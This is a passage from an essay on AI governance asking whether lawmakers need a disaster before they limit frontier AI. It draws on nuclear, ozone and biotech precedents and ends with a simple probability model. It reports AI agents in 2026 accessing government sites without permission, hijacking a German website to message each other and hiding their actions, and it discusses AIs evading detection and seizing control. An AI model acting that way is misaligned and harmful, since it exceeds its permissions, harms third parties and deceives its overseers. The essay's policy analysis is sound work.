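The claims may also hold for some laws and not others. Companies have more reason to fight a binding limit, such as one that stops them from releasing a profitable model, than a disclosure rule that makes them describe their risks or report what went wrong. A government therefore probably needs stronger evidence or more public pressure to impose a binding limit.

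### Do governments act only after harm?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could get world leaders to act on AI safety. Kennedy (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warns that an AI "Chernobyl" is coming.

Extreme AI risk sounds like science fiction to many legislators, companies lobby against restrictions, and voters rarely punish a politician for failing to prevent something that hasn't happened. A disaster could change all of this within days, which is the main argument for counting on a warning shot.

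A warning shot is not strictly necessary for disclosure rules. Five governments passed frontier AI laws before any catastrophe and justified them mostly with forecasts. ChatGPT's release could count as a warning shot, but it doesn't explain why these five acted, because every government had that warning and many did nothing.

There are fewer examples of binding limits, but they don't clearly support the view either. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the market, although the Commission has had that power only since August 2026. The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bans failed because the two governors objected, so binding limits came fairly close to becoming law without a disaster.

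The Trump administration went further through executive action. In June 2026, a month before the intrusion, its export controls made Anthropic disable two of its models. Alan Rozenshtein, a senior editor at Lawfare, argued that export controls were already working as a de facto kill switch, with serious due-process problems. Officials were responding to the models' capabilities rather than to harm they had caused. But an order like this is much easier to reverse than a statute, and developers can't predict what would trigger the next one.

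### Limits that came before a disaster

Governments have occasionally imposed binding limits on other technologies before a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had put one there, and both already had missiles that could reach the other, so neither gave up much by signing.

Genetic engineering in the 1970s is a closer comparison. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in 1976 without an outbreak to prompt them. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required laboratories to contain others according to the estimated risk.

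These guidelines did limit research, but they were unusually easy to impose. The scientists had asked for rules, the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke them, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The guidelines did not apply to privately funded companies. Congress considered bills to cover those companies but passed none. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as researchers became less worried about the risks.

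AI had a partial equivalent of the biologists' request in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development and OpenAI's agreed the same day. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call but did not make similar commitments. Unlike the biologists in 1974, AI companies have shareholders and customers who can sue them for working more slowly. Four subscribers to AI services then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that a coordinated slowdown violated antitrust law.

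Both historical cases show that a government can impose limits before a disaster when the people it restricts have little to lose or want the rules. Frontier AI companies have a lot to lose, so the cases are only mildly encouraging.

### The argument that no disaster is necessary

Some people who want to stop the development of more powerful AI think the usual comparisons with oil spills and plane crashes are misleading. They argue that politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including politicians, so a leader who understood the danger would treat it like a possible war with a rival power. On this view, leaders fail to act because they aren't paying attention or don't understand the danger, and campaigners can change that without a deadly disaster.

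Supporters point out that governments recognized the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. They also note that concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years without a catastrophe, and that job losses could create the political will to restrict AI even if one never occurs.

The nuclear comparison is much less reassuring than its proponents suggest. Governments that understood what an atomic bomb could do responded by trying to build one first. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details and built tens of thousands of weapons. Leaders who understand that AI is powerful may likewise conclude that their own country must have it first.

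The argument also depends on persuasion alone convincing leaders of an unprecedented danger. The state laws show that legislators will act on a forecast, but those laws required little of companies. Politicians who believed they might die should require far more than a yearly document, and no legislature has yet acted as if it believed this.

### Three nuclear accidents and a hole in the ozone layer

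Nuclear power is useful for testing whether one event is enough, because three famous accidents involving the same technology led to quite different responses.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, about 140,000 people left the area, though very little radiation had escaped. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the American industry founded an institute that inspected plants and set operating standards. Companies cancelled many planned reactors over the next few years. Other governments studied the accident and improved their training and emergency planning but signed no treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and the United States could fix its own regulator.

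A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two binding treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on emergency assistance. They could move this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had both Cold War blocs as members and employed people who could draft a treaty.

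Russell and many others cite Chernobyl as the kind of shock that produces regulation. Within months of that accident, the worst in nuclear history, governments adopted a treaty with disclosure rules, but international safety obligations took eight years. Neither of the two early treaties set safety requirements for reactors. Governments adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear plants in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties.

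The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but the international response was only a non-binding action plan. Germany, on the other side of the world, took its oldest reactors offline within days, and that summer its parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The country had a decades-old anti-nuclear movement and had passed a phase-out law in 2002, which a later government had weakened only months before the accident. Germany's response depended far more on that movement and the earlier law than on any harm to Germans.

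The effort to protect the ozone layer is the most encouraging case. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Industry fought regulation for a decade, though the United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits these gases, in 1987. By then the United Nations Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and switched to supporting regulation.

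### Five conditions, from a small sample

Researchers in AI governance have compared several of these cases with the COVID-19 pandemic. They concluded that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions:

- a trusted institution with technical expertise already exists and can bring governments together;
- people can clearly identify what caused the harm;
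- the harm crosses borders;
- governments' political incentives favour cooperation;
- workable solutions are ready.

The sample is too small and too selective to support firm predictions. It consists of well-documented cases that people in AI governance already cite, which leaves out events that alarmed experts and were then forgotten. The conditions overlap, and anyone classifying the cases already knows how each one ended. The ozone case also fits less well than it seems to, because the decisive measurements linking the hole to chlorofluorocarbons came out only after governments had signed the protocol. The list also concerns treaties, and a national legislature doesn't need harm to cross a border before it can act.

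The July intrusion met more of these conditions than one might expect. OpenAI's admission settled which company's models were responsible, and legislators had plenty of proposals ready. Other incidents did cross borders. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents accessed or probed Australian government websites without permission, and that in May they had hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. But no AI body has the standing that the atomic energy agency had in 1986, and American politicians did not agree on what to do.

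That disagreement extended to Congress. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

A warning shot can create a demand for action that politicians then meet with a voluntary promise instead of a law. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier in September. Lau and colleagues report that on 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that committed the companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord may improve safety. It also gave politicians something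 to show for their concern without a vote in Congress, as the earlier international summits had.

### People have to know what the event means

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development criticize their own side for counting on warning shots. They argue that an event changes minds only if people already understand what it implies, and that hoping for a disaster is wrong in itself when the aim is to prevent one.

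They illustrate this with an imagined AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills thousands of patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, most of the public has lost interest, and some commentators are debating whether those patients should have been on life support.

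The July intrusion was much less confusing than this, because OpenAI soon admitted responsibility. But experts still disagreed about what it meant, and most of the political response didn't come until September, around the time prominent industry insiders raised the alarm. That timing fits the campaigners' view, though it has other possible explanations.

ChatGPT is a harder case for the campaigners, because its release in November 2022 changed the European Parliament's approach to the AI Act even though most of the public had no theory of AI risk. The campaigners reply that ChatGPT worked as a warning for people who already knew enough to see what it implied. But the release seems to have mattered in Brussels because a few lawmakers had a relevant bill in front of them. Public understanding may matter less for a technical law that few voters will hear about than for a ban that companies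 will spend millions fighting.

### The wrong lesson

A warning shot can also push governments to compete rather than regulate. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans feared that a larger one might carry nuclear warheads. The United States responded by joining a space race, and the Outer Space Treaty came almost ten years later.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes how this could happen with AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say the real danger was bad people, and that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Hugging Face's chief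 executive drew a similar but milder lesson in July, saying companies under attack needed open models without restrictions.

COVID-19 is the supplement's main historical example. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but even a small chance that it did seems a strong reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, especially since few laboratories do it. Yet the supplement found that in August 2025 this research was continuing around the world with few restrictions, apart from some American moves to defund it, and that the subject had become more partisan.

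According to the supplement, a misplaced reaction could also help. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify an invasion, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could similarly use a minor disaster caused by a much weaker system. The invasion is an unsettling precedent for good policy, and the response would depend heavily on who is in office and what they already want.

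*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that fear alone would slow a race between AI developers. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it.

A warning shot could speed up a race between AI companies, since most of them probably believe they are more careful than their rivals. As a made-up example, suppose two companies are racing and each assumes the other will finish if it stops. If both systems carry a 10 percent risk of disaster, stopping doesn't make the disaster less likely, so a company that learns the disaster would be twice as bad has no more reason to stop. But if a company thinks its own system carries a 10 percent risk and its rival's carries 20 percent, it believes winning would halve the risk, so it has more reason to hurry the worse it expects the disaster to be.

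In this model, a warning shot helps only if it changes what developers stand to gain or lose, for example through rules that make them liable for damage or require them to share extreme profits. Fear alone wouldn't change the race, which is an argument for law. But this argument assumes that each developer expects its rivals to keep racing. OpenAI's quick response to Anthropic's call in September suggests that companies may slow down when they think others will too, although neither company knew how long the other would keep its promise.

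The intrusion and the alarms that followed seem to have made lawmakers more willing to consider binding limits. By early December, Congress had three proposals before it that would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast a company's models improve. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which is close to what the race model recommends. Because these are still proposals, they are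 evidence that warning shots can change what politicians will discuss, but only weak evidence about what they will enact.

### Would the warning come in time?

A warning shot helps only if it comes in time, and *Will there be warning shots?* argues that the most dangerous kind of AI would give no warning at all. A superintelligence that wanted to take control would act only when it could win, so by the time anyone noticed, humanity would already have lost. Any useful warning therefore has to come from a weaker system, which may do nothing dramatic because the damage an AI causes would not grow in proportion to its capability.

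*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argued that warning shots may become rarer as AI systems grow more capable, whether or not developers get better at making them safe. One likely reason is that more capable systems can better tell when people are watching. A year without warning shots would be hard to interpret, since models might have become safer or just better at avoiding detection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing. Investigators later found out, but a more capable system might have avoided detection.

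The world could still get warnings even if these arguments are right. Dozens of incidents in 2026 were warnings from systems well short of superintelligence. If the ability to deceive people improves gradually, many systems should try and fail before one succeeds. But nobody can tell from past failures when the first success will come, or whether it has already happened.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* favours early warnings because people can control a weaker system more easily and have longer to respond. But early warnings also tend to be less frightening. In a forecasting study co-written by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people sceptical of AI risk estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1 percent. They expected to raise that only to 0.25 percent if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. An event that could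 persuade committed sceptics might therefore be too severe to count as a warning, though legislators don't have to expect human extinction to support a law.

Repetition could also dull the response. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts that each new escape attempt will seem like old news, because AI systems have already tried something similar. So far this has not happened. When Anthropic disclosed in September that one of its models had reached outside systems during a test for the fourth time, political interest in AI safety was growing. But a few months is too short to rule out fatigue, and companies may learn to present such incidents as routine.

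A warning also has to reach people who can act on it. OpenAI officials knew about the German website for weeks before Reuters reported it in September. Where state laws exempt most incidents without injuries from reporting, the public learns of those incidents only if companies disclose them, reporters uncover them or victims notice an attack. Broader reporting rules would reveal more warnings, which is one way a modest disclosure law could make binding limits more likely later.

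Legislation then adds its own delay. The Oil Pollution Act took Congress almost seventeen months, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. At that pace, a warning would have to come about 35 months before the danger it concerned. Kennedy writes that Hinton thinks AI is already close to developing its own successors without human help. If he is right, nearly three years is far too long. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers could help by letting the commerce secretary order a halt almost immediately, but only if the law had passed before they were needed.

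### Preparing for a warning or acting without one

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, can show where effort might do the most good. Let *w* be the chance that a clear warning shot comes in time, *s* the chance that adequate law follows if it does, and *a* the chance that adequate law passes without one. The total chance of adequate law is:

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*a*

Suppose *w* is 0.6, *s* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.1. The total chance of success is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. Most of that comes from the warning shot, but the chance of failure is still 78 percent. Someone who just waits for a warning shot accepts poor odds, even if one is more likely than not to come.

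Campaigners could try to raise *s*, for example by drafting emergency legislation and explaining in advance what certain incidents would mean. Or they could try to raise *a* by building a coalition for a law now. The table also shows results for a less likely timely warning, with *w* at 0.3.

| Change | Total if *w* = 0.6 | Total if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Raise *s* from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
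| Raise *a* from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Raise both by 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Raising *s* helps only if a warning comes, and raising *a* helps only if none does. If the two could be raised by the same amount, preparing for a warning would therefore be better when *w* is above one half, and working for a law without one would be better when *w* is below it. People who accept the argument that dangerous AI gives no warning should put most of their effort into acting now. People impressed by how many incidents came to light in 2026 have more reason to prepare for the next one.

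Making warnings more likely to come to light helps less in this case. Raising *w* from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the total only from 0.22 to 0.26, because even a clear warning usually doesn't lead to adequate law when *s* is 0.3. Better incident reporting would raise the total more if someone had already prepared a response.

The low value of *a* applies to binding limits. For disclosure rules in a place like California, *a* was clearly much higher, since SB 53 passed without a disaster. A campaigner who wants only disclosure therefore has less reason to wait for a disaster than one who wants the power to block a model.

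The formula assumes that both improvements are equally hard to make, which nobody knows. It also treats law as either adequate or inadequate, when a weak law might make a stronger one easier to pass or give politicians an excuse to stop. It ignores the harm a warning shot does and the possibility that it could speed up the race. It treats *s* and *a* as separate, although much of the work that raises one also raises the other. If a bill fails this year, legislators can take it up again after an accident, and a coalition that forms to pass a law now will still exist if the warning comes later. If the same work raised both by 0.2, the total would be 0.42 with *w* at 0.6 and 0.36 with *w* at 0.3, so it would matter much less who was right about the warning.
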